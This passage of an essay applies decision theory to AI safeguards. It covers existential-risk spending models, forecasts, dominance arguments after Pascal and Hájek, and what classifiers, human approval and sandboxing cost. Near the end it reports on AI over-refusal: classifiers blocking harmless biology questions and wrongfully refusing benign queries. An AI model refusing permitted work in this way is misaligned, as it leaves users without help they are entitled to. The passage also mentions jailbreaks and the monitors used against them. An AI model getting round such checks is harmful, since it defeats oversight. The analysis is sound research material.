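where ξ is the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the length of the period in years, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Since WTP is proportional to the risk, spending stops being worthwhile when δ₀ falls below about a third of 1%.

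Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of zeros fell to 13%. These averages are not quite recommendations, because each simulation finds the best budget for someone who knows the risk. A government has to set one budget without knowing the risk, and the best single budget may differ from the average. Jones also had to choose the ranges from which the simulations drew, so his results show how much the best budget depends on unknown quantities more than they show what to spend.

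Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He doubts its comparison with Covid-19 because the pandemic caused identifiable deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also questions whether one can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposed safety measures affect both. This is his most serious objection, since the model leaves out any benefits of AI that safety measures would delay. For scale, he puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP and spending on preventing climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%.

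Lashkari also asks whether maximising expected utility is right when nobody knows the probability, and suggests choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across a range of probabilities is highest. In Jones's model this would increase spending, because whatever a government spends, its expected utility is lowest when the risk is at the top of the range. If the range is 0% to 2% and the other assumptions stay at their baseline values, the government would budget as though the risk were 2%, and spend 23.2% of GDP. The top of the range, which may be little more than a guess, would then determine the whole budget.

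### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

Jones considered a risk of 1% conservative because surveys of AI researchers had produced higher figures. The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. In its fourth, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey.

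The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a different question, about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The respondents were AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The medians below come from a Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr published in September 2026.

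| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or severe loss of power | – | – | – | 10% |
| AI experts | Over 10% of people killed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | – |
| Superforecasters | Over 10% of people killed | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | – |

Both groups in the Institute's study roughly doubled their estimates when asked to assume rapid progress in AI.

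Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no stated deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

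Part of this spread arises because the questions differ. For instance, a catastrophe can be much less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual, but a financial loss of over $100 billion could count as catastrophic. Disagreement remains even when the question is the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a collaboration between 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

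Survey results also depend on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference from AI researchers to the audience having chosen to attend. AI Impacts' survey may have a milder form of this problem, because only about 10% of the researchers it invited responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions took the perspective of people who already feared disaster. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that three differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the exact wording made little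 difference, but it doesn't show that those who declined would have given similar answers.

Agreement can also mislead when the answers have a common source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% from 241 language models asked AI Impacts' question. Their answers are not independent, so they add much less evidence than 241 separate judgements would.

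None of these figures is the p in Table 3, which is the probability that one particular system is dangerous before anyone decides how to handle it. A survey respondent may give a low figure because they think governments will regulate AI well, so a low figure doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology illustrates the problem with asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact is close to zero, but only because they would act. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk without human action and then estimate how much action reduces it. The reader doubts that anyone can do this for AI, since companies already work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

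Disagreement about a probability affects a decision only if the break-even point lies between the competing estimates. The safeguard that costs 10 and prevents 80,000 units of harm is justified whether the probability of harm is 0.1% or 50%. In Jones's model, however, the break-even point of about a third of 1% lies between the superforecasters' estimates for 2030 and 2050, so their figures could support either heavy spending or none, depending on when the danger arrives.

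### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tokson was answering in his defence of maximin, think that governments should not use such estimates. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. An astronomer can use physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and governance will develop. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100, while forecasting specialists gave 0.38%, even after the two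 groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that checking forecasters' past predictions doesn't show which of them to trust about rare events. A forecaster could overstate every small risk a thousandfold without anyone noticing. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they predict, but one never reports a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing in their scores that the other is better, an observer would have to collect about a hundred million predictions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

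titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a count of deaths from existing AI would suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but the worry is about technology that does not exist yet. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a broader complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, which is that scientific claims must be open to being proved or disproved. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade will pass that test badly, because survival would be the likelier result even if the estimate were right.

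Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability estimate reasonable people can reject is not enough. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and they think forecasts of nearer and more measurable developments, such as AI's effects on jobs, can be useful.

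Their standard resembles the test for no-regret measures in climate policy, and meeting it is a good reason for a government to adopt measures that pay for themselves. But it is a poor guide to the choice in Table 3. If the risk is negligible, monitoring yields about 90 and releasing yields about 100, so by this standard monitoring does more harm than good and the developer should release the system. Releasing is the best choice only if danger is less than 11% likely, so a developer who follows the standard acts as though the probability were low without ever stating one.

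Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people. The principle is reasonable for a government considering whether to ban open release of AI models. It has little force for a developer deciding whether to monitor its own system, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. The principle also can't support their claim that restrictions would increase the risk. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology points out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

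*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who is usually right. That seems true of predictions about next year's AI systems, but the example of the two forecasters shows why it isn't true of extinction. Stating a probability of extinction helps less, but it still lets other people compare the number with a break-even point and see whether a policy follows from it, which they can't do with a phrase like "serious concern".

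### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander warns against a different mistake, which is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of making this mistake on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire or printing, that extinction by AI is one distant possibility among many, and that society should "take the plunge".

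Alexander's counterexample is a hundred-mile-long alien starship that astronomers see approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but that would be no reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, one of which is killing everyone, would not make the probability of that outcome 1%, because the items aren't equally likely and the list could be made longer.

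History doesn't establish the probability either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor, and says that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the lack of a suitable comparison is a reason not to give a number. Alexander thinks people should argue for the best number they can, and his own estimate is 33%.

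His further claim, that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, is weaker. It applies Laplace's rule to two states, so it is open to his own objection about the aliens. His main point doesn't depend on it. In Table 3, a developer who releases the system because nobody knows the risk is treating the unknown probability of harm as though it were below 11%, while one who halts it for the same reason is treating it as though it were above 82%. Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the fallacy outright, since they never infer that AI is safe.

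### Stochastic dominance

Even people who accept rough probabilities may hesitate to maximise expected utility, because a tiny chance of an enormous disaster can outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager. Jones's model avoids the most extreme version of this problem by counting only people alive today. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) proposes a more general remedy, replacing expected utility with a weaker principle called stochastic dominance.

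One act stochastically dominates another when, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. In Tarsney's example, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Neither ticket is better in every state. But both offer a 50% chance of at least $1, and only the tails ticket offers any chance of $2, so the tails ticket stochastically dominates. Almost all decision theorists, including many who reject expected utility, agree that people should not choose a stochastically dominated act.

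The example depends on the coin being fair. If tails had a probability of 40%, the tails ticket would have a 40% chance of paying at least $1 and the heads ticket a 60% chance, so neither would stochastically dominate the other. Someone with no probability for tails can't tell whether one ticket stochastically dominates the other.

Stochastic dominance looks unhelpful in Table 3, even with probabilities. Unless the danger is certain, releasing offers some chance of 100 and monitoring offers none, so monitoring does not stochastically dominate. Tarsney observes that this can change when the chooser cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how much already exists. The developer's choice then adds to a large and uncertain background value.

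Suppose that danger is 30% likely. If the system is harmless, monitoring lowers the total by 10 units compared with releasing, so it misses a target that releasing would have hit if the background falls within a certain stretch 10 units wide. If the system is dangerous, monitoring raises the total by 80 units, so it hits a target that releasing would have missed if the background falls within a stretch 80 units wide. Multiplying each width by the probability of its state gives 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the first stretch and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for the second, which is more than three times as large. The two stretches lie within 200 units of each other. If the background is so spread out that no value is more than three times as likely as another within 200 units, monitoring is more likely than releasing to reach any given target, and so it stochastically dominates releasing.

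Tarsney proves more generally that, with enough background uncertainty, an act with higher expected utility stochastically dominates its rival. The probabilities of extreme background values must not fall too quickly, which rules out a bell curve. For monitoring and releasing, the break-even probability is still 11%, where 10(1 − p) equals 80p. The developer therefore reaches the same verdict as before, but from a principle that is much harder to reject.

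The principle is also less demanding than expected utility maximisation when a disaster is very unlikely. A safeguard that costs 10 units and has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a loss of a trillion units has an expected benefit of 1,000, so a developer who maximises expected utility should buy it. But if the background varies by only a few thousand units, the safeguard raises the chance of reaching any given target by at most one in a billion, while its cost lowers the chance of reaching some targets by far more. It doesn't stochastically dominate going without, so Tarsney would permit the developer to refuse it. This gives a principled reason to reject the most extreme Pascalian arguments while still taking a 5% or 30% danger seriously.

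Tarsney assumes throughout that the chooser has a precise probability for every relevant possibility. A developer with only a range has to check whether the relation holds at every probability in it. If the range is 5% to 50%, the relation does not hold at every probability, however uncertain the background, because monitoring has a lower expected utility than releasing when the probability is 5%.

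## Does superdominance bind someone who has no probabilities?

A developer who has no probability for danger cannot use expected utility or stochastic dominance, but can still use superdominance because it compares only outcomes. In Table 1, containing a system yields 0 whether the system is harmless or dangerous, while releasing it yields 0 or −100. It seems obvious that the developer should contain the system. This could mean that containing it is never the worse choice (the weak conclusion), or that rationality requires containing it, so that releasing it would be a mistake (the strong conclusion). The weak conclusion has a short proof, but philosophers disagree about the strong one.

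### The proof

An act's expected utility is an average of its possible utilities, with their probabilities as weights. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it or higher than the highest. So if A superdominates B,

EU(A) ≥ min over s of u(A, s) ≥ max over s of u(B, s) ≥ EU(B)

where EU stands for expected utility. The outer inequalities hold for any average, and the middle one is part of the definition of superdominance. A's expected utility is therefore at least as high as B's under every assignment of probabilities, and the developer can know this without choosing one. In Table 1, if p is the probability of danger, containing has an expected utility of 0 and releasing has an expected utility of −100p, which is never above 0.

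The proof works even if the probability of danger depends on which act is chosen. Suppose a system were 90% likely to be dangerous if people interfered with it and 10% likely otherwise. In Table 1, containing would still be worth 0 and releasing −10. In Table 2, where monitoring only weakly dominates releasing, monitoring would be worth −8 and releasing 80.

To see when A is strictly better, assume that the acts do not affect the states. The difference in expected utility is then

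EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ P(s) [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

No term in this sum is negative, because A does at least as well as B in every state. The sum is positive if any state in which A does better has a probability above zero, and otherwise it is zero. In Table 1 the difference is 100p, so a developer should contain the system whether they put the probability of danger at one in a million or one in two. If p is 0, the two acts tie.

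The same exception applies to the magician's coin. Someone who is certain it has two tails expects to win 1 from either bet, so they have no reason to prefer heads.

### Hájek's objection

Hájek argued against Hacking in "Blaise and Bayes" that all three of Pascal's main arguments are invalid, and he concluded the same in *The (In)validity of Pascal’s Wager* (2018). An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains how the first wager can fail this test. A strict atheist can accept Pascal's table but give God's existence a probability of 0. In the table, wagering for God does better only if God exists, and the outcomes tie if God does not, so rationality doesn't require this atheist to wager for God.

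Hájek's best-known objection to Pascal is a different one, about the infinite reward in the later wager. If salvation has infinite utility, then tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is still infinite. By that measure, wagering outright is no better than tossing the coin. This problem doesn't arise in Table 1, where a developer who tossed a fair coin to decide whether to contain the system would have an expected utility of −50p, which is worse than containing it unless p is 0.

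One might try to answer the strict atheist with Superdominance+, which strengthens McClennen's original relation only by requiring that A be strictly better than B in at least one state. Pascal's table goes further in one respect. Finnigan quotes Hájek's remark that winning everything is strictly better than every outcome of wagering against God. Table 1 lacks this feature, because containing never yields more than 0 and releasing can also yield 0.

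A larger gain in the column where God exists gives the strict atheist no new reason to wager, because he multiplies it by 0. By the usual convention, even an infinite reward multiplied by 0 is 0. Similarly, raising the harm in Table 1 from 100 to a trillion gives no new reason for caution to a developer who is certain that the system is harmless. In his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hájek says that none of the increasingly strong senses of superdominance he considers creates a requirement.

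Superduperdominance, in which A's worst outcome is strictly better than B's best, is an exception. The middle inequality in the proof becomes strict, and A has the higher expected utility under any probabilities, including zero. Hájek accepts that Pascal's closing argument, which has this form, is valid. (Strict dominance would be enough if the acts do not affect the states.)

A few safeguards may meet this condition. Suppose disconnecting an old program saves 5 units in running costs, and nobody gains anything by leaving it connected.

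| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect | 5 | 5 |
| Leave connected | 0 | −100 |

The owner should disconnect the program whatever the probability of danger, even if it is zero. But an owner who is certain the program is harmless disconnects it only to save money. The argument applies to everyone because it no longer depends on the danger.

### Why the Buddha's wager may still fail

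Finnigan also finds superduperdominance in the Buddha's advice to householders, because praise in this life is better than censure. Someone who is certain that there is no rebirth can delete the column in which it occurs, and accepting the doctrine is still the better option. Finnigan adds that few people should do this, because giving rebirth a probability of zero means being absolutely certain that it is false, and physics is not complete enough to justify that certainty.

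She nevertheless concludes that rationality does not require anyone to accept the doctrine, because a valid argument still fails if one of its premises is false. The Buddha assumes that people who deny rebirth will behave badly. But someone who expects no punishment after death may still behave well, to earn praise or for some other reason. The wise would then praise believers and deniers alike, and if there is rebirth, both would be reborn well. The two rows would be identical, so neither would dominate. A defender could say that believers are more likely to behave well because they have an extra reason to, but this brings probabilities back into the argument.

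A safeguard's side benefits can disappear in the same way. If a developer without logs would find ordinary faults just as soon from customers' complaints, logging has no advantage when the system is harmless.

Finnigan also adapts the familiar objection that Pascal's reasoning supports too many religions. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason just as well this way. Hindus, Jains and Sikhs also believe in rebirth governed by karma, so the Buddha's argument doesn't favour the Buddhist account over theirs. A milder version of this problem affects safeguards. If disconnecting an unused program and deleting it both superdominate leaving it connected, the argument supports doing either but doesn't show which is better.

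### Having no probability is not the same as assigning zero

Most safeguards do not superduperdominate going without them, so their defenders need an answer to Hájek's objection. The natural answer is that a person with no probabilities does not assign a probability of zero. The strict atheist is extremely confident that God does not exist, whereas the bettor who knows nothing about the magician's coin has no opinion about how it will land, and so does not assign heads the zero probability that would make its column irrelevant.

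Hájek considers this answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that Pascal's argument is "apparently valid" if Pascal adds the premise that his reader assigns no probability to God's existence. But Hájek objects that Pascal soon contradicts this premise by assuming that the reader gives God's existence a positive probability.

That is a problem for Pascal's consistency more than for the rule. It may not be serious, because Pascal could offer one argument to readers who have no probability and another to readers who have a positive one. Neither argument would then apply to readers who assign a probability of zero, but one would apply to everyone else. A developer could defend containment in the same way, with one argument for colleagues who refuse to put any probability on danger and another for colleagues who think it unlikely.

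Hájek's "apparently" is reasonable, however, because it is not obvious where a requirement on people without probabilities would come from. It can't come from expected utility. In Table 1, containing is worth 0 whatever p is, but releasing has no expected utility for a developer with no value for p. Hájek and Jackson note in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, when discussing infinite rewards, that nothing can exceed an undefined quantity. The developer knows that containing would be at least as good for any value of p, but can't conclude that it has the higher expected utility.

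The requirement would therefore have to come from dominance itself, as a rule for people without probabilities. One good reason to accept the rule is that other decision rules agree with it in these cases. Suppose A and B are the only options and A superdominates B. Minimax regret favours A because A has no regret in any state and B has some. Laplace's rule favours A because it gives every state a positive probability. Hurwicz's rule favours A for any weight strictly between 0 and 1. A's score can't be below A's worst utility, B's can't be above B's best, and the scores would be equal only if every utility in the table were the same. Maximin either favours A or ranks the two equally. So people who use different rules for choosing without probabilities can still agree about Table 1.

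All of these rules take the list of states as given, though, and the strong conclusion depends on that list. Someone could add a state in which a pocket calculator destroys a city if its owner leaves it on a desk instead of in a drawer. Using the drawer has no drawback, so it superdominates using the desk. The rule then implies that anyone who leaves a calculator on a desk has made a mistake, which is hard to believe. The sensible response is that the extra state is not a real possibility and does not belong in the table. The requirement to contain a system therefore also depends on a judgement that the danger is a real possibility, much as Gardiner's use of maximin depends on a judgement that a threat is credible. That judgement has to be based on evidence, even if it doesn't need a numerical probability.

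### Possible states with a probability of zero

A probability of zero does not always mean impossibility, though the strict atheist in Hájek's objection may think that God's existence is impossible. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom, which has probability zero of decaying at exactly noon, because noon is one instant in a continuous range, yet could decay then. They think that someone who considers God's existence possible but gives it probability zero can ignore the expected utility argument, though they should still accept the dominance argument. This goes further than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in which a probability of zero is enough to avoid the requirement.

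Some philosophers hold that a rational person gives zero probability only to what is impossible, a principle called regularity. If they are right, a developer who thinks danger possible and assigns it a probability must assign more than zero, and the strong conclusion follows from the proof. But ordinary probability theory can't satisfy regularity when the states form a continuous range, as with the radium atom.

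A claim does not deserve a probability of 0 or 1 merely because it is necessarily true or necessarily false. Hájek and Jackson's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. People who can't prove or disprove it should not be certain either way. Similarly, if a program's code determines everything it will do, the danger may be impossible in principle, but an engineer who has not worked through the code is not justified in assuming so.

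Infinite cases also cause trouble for weak dominance. Alexander Pruss used one against it in *Null Probability, Dominance and Rotation* (2013). Suppose a fair spinner can stop at any point on a circle. Starting at one point and repeatedly turning by a fixed angle, chosen so that no point comes up twice, gives an endless sequence of points. A bet on all of these points weakly dominates a bet on all but the first. But rotating the circle by that angle turns the first set of points into the second, and a fair spinner favours no direction, so neither bet should be better. Superdominance avoids this conflict. Two bets that differ only by a rotation have the same possible payoffs, so one bet's worst payoff could be as good as the other's best only if all the payoffs were equal, in which case neither bet would be strictly better in any outcome.

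### Ranges that include zero

A developer might also give the probability of danger as a range, such as 0 to 10%, instead of a single figure. Hájek argued in 2000 that people whose range for God's existence starts at zero can escape Pascal's wager. He called them "skeptical agnostics" and, as Wójtowicz explains in *Argumentacja Alana Hájka dowodząca wadliwości zakładu Pascala*, thought such a range described many agnostics better than an exact probability would.

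Hájek compares belief and non-belief at each probability in the range. Duncan (2003) explains the implications in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal’s Wager?*. If believers are at least as well off as non-believers when God does not exist, even the skeptical agnostic should believe, because belief is at least as good at probability zero and better at every probability above it. If believers are worse off when God does not exist, non-belief is better at probability zero, but belief is better at every other probability because its reward is infinite. Hájek concludes that rationality then requires neither belief nor non-belief.

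Wójtowicz reports that Hájek rejects the reply that belief, which loses at only one point in the range, is almost always the better bet. Hájek seems right, since a single point need not be negligible. The range contains the probabilities that the person has not excluded, but it doesn't show how likely each of them is.

A probability range that includes zero therefore does little to weaken a superdominance argument for safeguards, but it may defeat arguments that fall short of superdominance. Suppose the developer's range in Table 1 is 0 to 10%. Containing the system ties with releasing it at zero and is better at every other probability, so by Hájek's comparison the developer should contain it. Now suppose that containment lowers the value of the outcome by 1 unit in either state. Releasing is then better for probabilities below 1% and containing is better above that, so the comparison no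 longer determines what the developer should do.

Duncan argues that a rational person should not include zero in the range at all, because doing so is dogmatic. When someone learns new evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of danger, D, as

P(D | E) = P(E | D) P(D) / P(E)

If P(D) was 0, it stays 0 whatever the evidence. Suppose an engineer whose range is 0 to 10% sees the system do something that a dangerous system is 100 times more likely to do than a harmless one. The top of the range rises to about 92%, but the bottom stays at zero. If the bottom had been 0.1%, it would have risen to about 9%. Duncan, who does not believe in God, says that a booming voice from above and the parting of a sea might change his mind. He also points out that people with zero in their range would refuse to pay even a penny for a bet that would win them $100 million if God exists.

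Hájek suggested treating people who have no probabilities as if they had a probability range from 0 to 100%. Duncan doubts this, because no evidence could ever move either end of that range, and he doesn't think anyone is likely to be so rigidly uncertain. If he is right, an objection to ranges that include zero does not automatically apply to people who have no probabilities.

Duncan also argues that people with ranges can use the rules for choosing without probabilities, applying them to expected utilities instead of outcomes. He imagines a choice between two free lottery tickets:

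| | Prize | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $3,000 | Between 0 and 2/3 | $0 to $2,000 |
| Ticket B | $5,997 | Between 1/3 and 1 | $1,999 to $5,997 |

Hájek had proposed a second way of comparing ranges, by which one option is determinately better only if every expected utility in its range is higher than every expected utility in the other's range. This amounts to superduperdominance between expected utilities. The two tickets' ranges overlap by a dollar, so neither ticket is determinately better by this rule, which Duncan finds unacceptable. Ticket B has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum, and its expected value can be at most a dollar lower than Ticket A's. It is therefore the better choice under maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule.

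In Table 1, with a range of 0 to 10%, containing is worth 0 and releasing is worth between −10 and 0. Because the ranges meet at 0, Hájek's stricter rule does not settle the choice, while maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule (unless it counts only the best case) favour containing. Duncan's approach can also justify a safeguard that has a downside, but then the result depends heavily on the top of the range. If containing lowers the payoff by 1 unit in either state, maximin favours it only if the top of the range is above 1%. Duncan derives a similar condition for religious belief. If divine punishment would be a thousand times as bad as false belief, maximin permits non-belief only for someone whose range goes no higher than one in a thousand.

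### What people mean when they say nobody knows the risk

When a developer says that nobody knows how likely a system is to do harm, they may mean that no reliable estimate exists, or they may have no degree of belief about the danger at all. Neither is the same as assigning the danger a probability of zero. The table shows what follows in each case if Table 1 is accurate and the acts do not affect the states.

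| The developer's view of danger | Can containing be the worse choice? | Must the developer contain the system? |
|---|---|---|
| A probability above zero, but no reliable estimate | No | Yes |
| No degree of belief | No | Yes, if danger is a real possibility and dominance is a rule people must follow |
| A probability of zero | No | No, unless dominance applies to possible states with zero probability |

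Most people who complain about the lack of evidence probably belong in the top row. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide governments, but someone can accept that and still have some degree of belief in the danger. A version of Duncan's bet can show whether a developer does. Suppose the developer can buy, for a penny, a ticket that pays $100 million if the system turns out to be dangerous. A developer who buys it for the prize gives danger a probability above zero, and in Table 1 every such probability leads to the same choice, however unreliable the estimate.

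People who have no degree of belief are harder to find. An official facing an entirely unfamiliar technology might sincerely refuse to bet on either side at any odds. The strong conclusion still seems reasonable for this official, given how many rules lead to it, but it rests on accepting dominance as a requirement and not on the proof.

A critic who says that nobody has shown the danger to be likely has not claimed that its probability is zero. Claiming that would avoid the strong conclusion, but the critic would have to be certain that the system is harmless. Such certainty is reasonable about a pocket calculator, but rarely about complex software that nobody fully understands.

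Whether the strong conclusion is needed depends on who is using the argument. A developer who wants to contain its own system only has to show that doing so is not a mistake, and the weak conclusion is enough for that. A regulator who wants to show that a reluctant developer is being irrational needs the strong one. A developer who is certain that its system is harmless can correctly reply that expected utility gives it no reason to contain the system. But if Table 1 is accurate, containment leaves this developer no worse off, so it has no reason to resist either. If it resists anyway, the most likely explanation is that containment has a downside and the zeros in Table 1 are wrong.

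## What safeguards cost when the system is harmless

A developer who resists containment because it has a downside is making the same objection as Pascal's imagined opponent, "I may perhaps wager too much." In *Pensées*, Pascal replies with a different argument. He supposes that the chances of winning and losing are equal, that the stake is one life, and that the prize is some number of lives. If the prize is two lives, he says, the opponent "might still wager", and if it is three, refusing would be imprudent. Expected utility gives the same answers, because an even chance of two lives is worth the one life staked, and an even chance of three is worth more. By this stage Pascal no longer claims that someone who loses the bet loses nothing, only that "what you stake is finite".

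He needed a new argument because any cost in the harmless state, however small, defeats dominance. The expected-utility case for containment instead grows steadily stronger as the cost shrinks. If containment in Table 1 costs c in either state, it is better whenever the probability of danger is above c/100, which is one in a million if c is 0.0001.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that some safeguards on AI are very cheap, but it is hard to find one that is free.

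### Classifiers and wrongful refusals

Some AI companies use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan users' messages to a model and its outputs, and block exchanges that look dangerous. The danger is mostly misuse, so the harmless state is when the user has an ordinary purpose.

Anthropic introduced such a system in 2025. In tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it also used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. The company then tried a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation together, which more than halved successful jailbreaks but added 50% to the computing power needed. Its later design screens every exchange with a probe of the model's internal activity, which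 needs little computing power, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier. This design adds about 1% to the computing power needed, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, reports that it uses a fortieth as much computing power as the classifier that reads both sides. Better engineering has therefore removed most of the extra computing and refusals, though a rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals per million harmless queries.

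Other forms of monitoring take more resources. After a security incident in 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring to alert staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* puts the computing power this monitoring requires at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

The number of wrongful refusals also depends on how cautious the developer wants to be. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and explains that a weaker model answers the blocked requests. At launch, almost every question about biology triggered the switch to the weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered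 it.

IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had predicted fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a switch on about 8% of its tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, scored the model twice, once with the weaker model's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Under the second method, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A safeguard can therefore have little effect on average performance while making the system much less useful to one group of users.

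Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. Professional biologists still get the weaker model for work such as virology and drug development.

### Human approval and restricted access

Human oversight takes time. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so most of the time users spend on approvals has no effect on safety. If a programmer receives 200 requests a day and takes ten seconds to read each one, approvals take over half an hour a day.

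Many users evidently find the approval requests excessive. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched off at least some of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with none. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company began replacing the requests with an automatic classifier. It says business customers using the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. That figure isn't a reliable measure of how much approvals reduce productivity, because the company describes no control group and teams that adopt new tools early may have been more productive anyway.

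The evidence about containment is better. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) on 89 ordinary programming tasks, with and without the restrictions that large organisations commonly impose. Under the strictest rules, an agent could contact only approved network addresses, could write to only a small part of the file system and had no administrator privileges. All twelve agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The table shows the agents with the largest and smallest changes.

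| Agent | Fall in success rate | Rise in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1 points | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.0 points | 16.0% |
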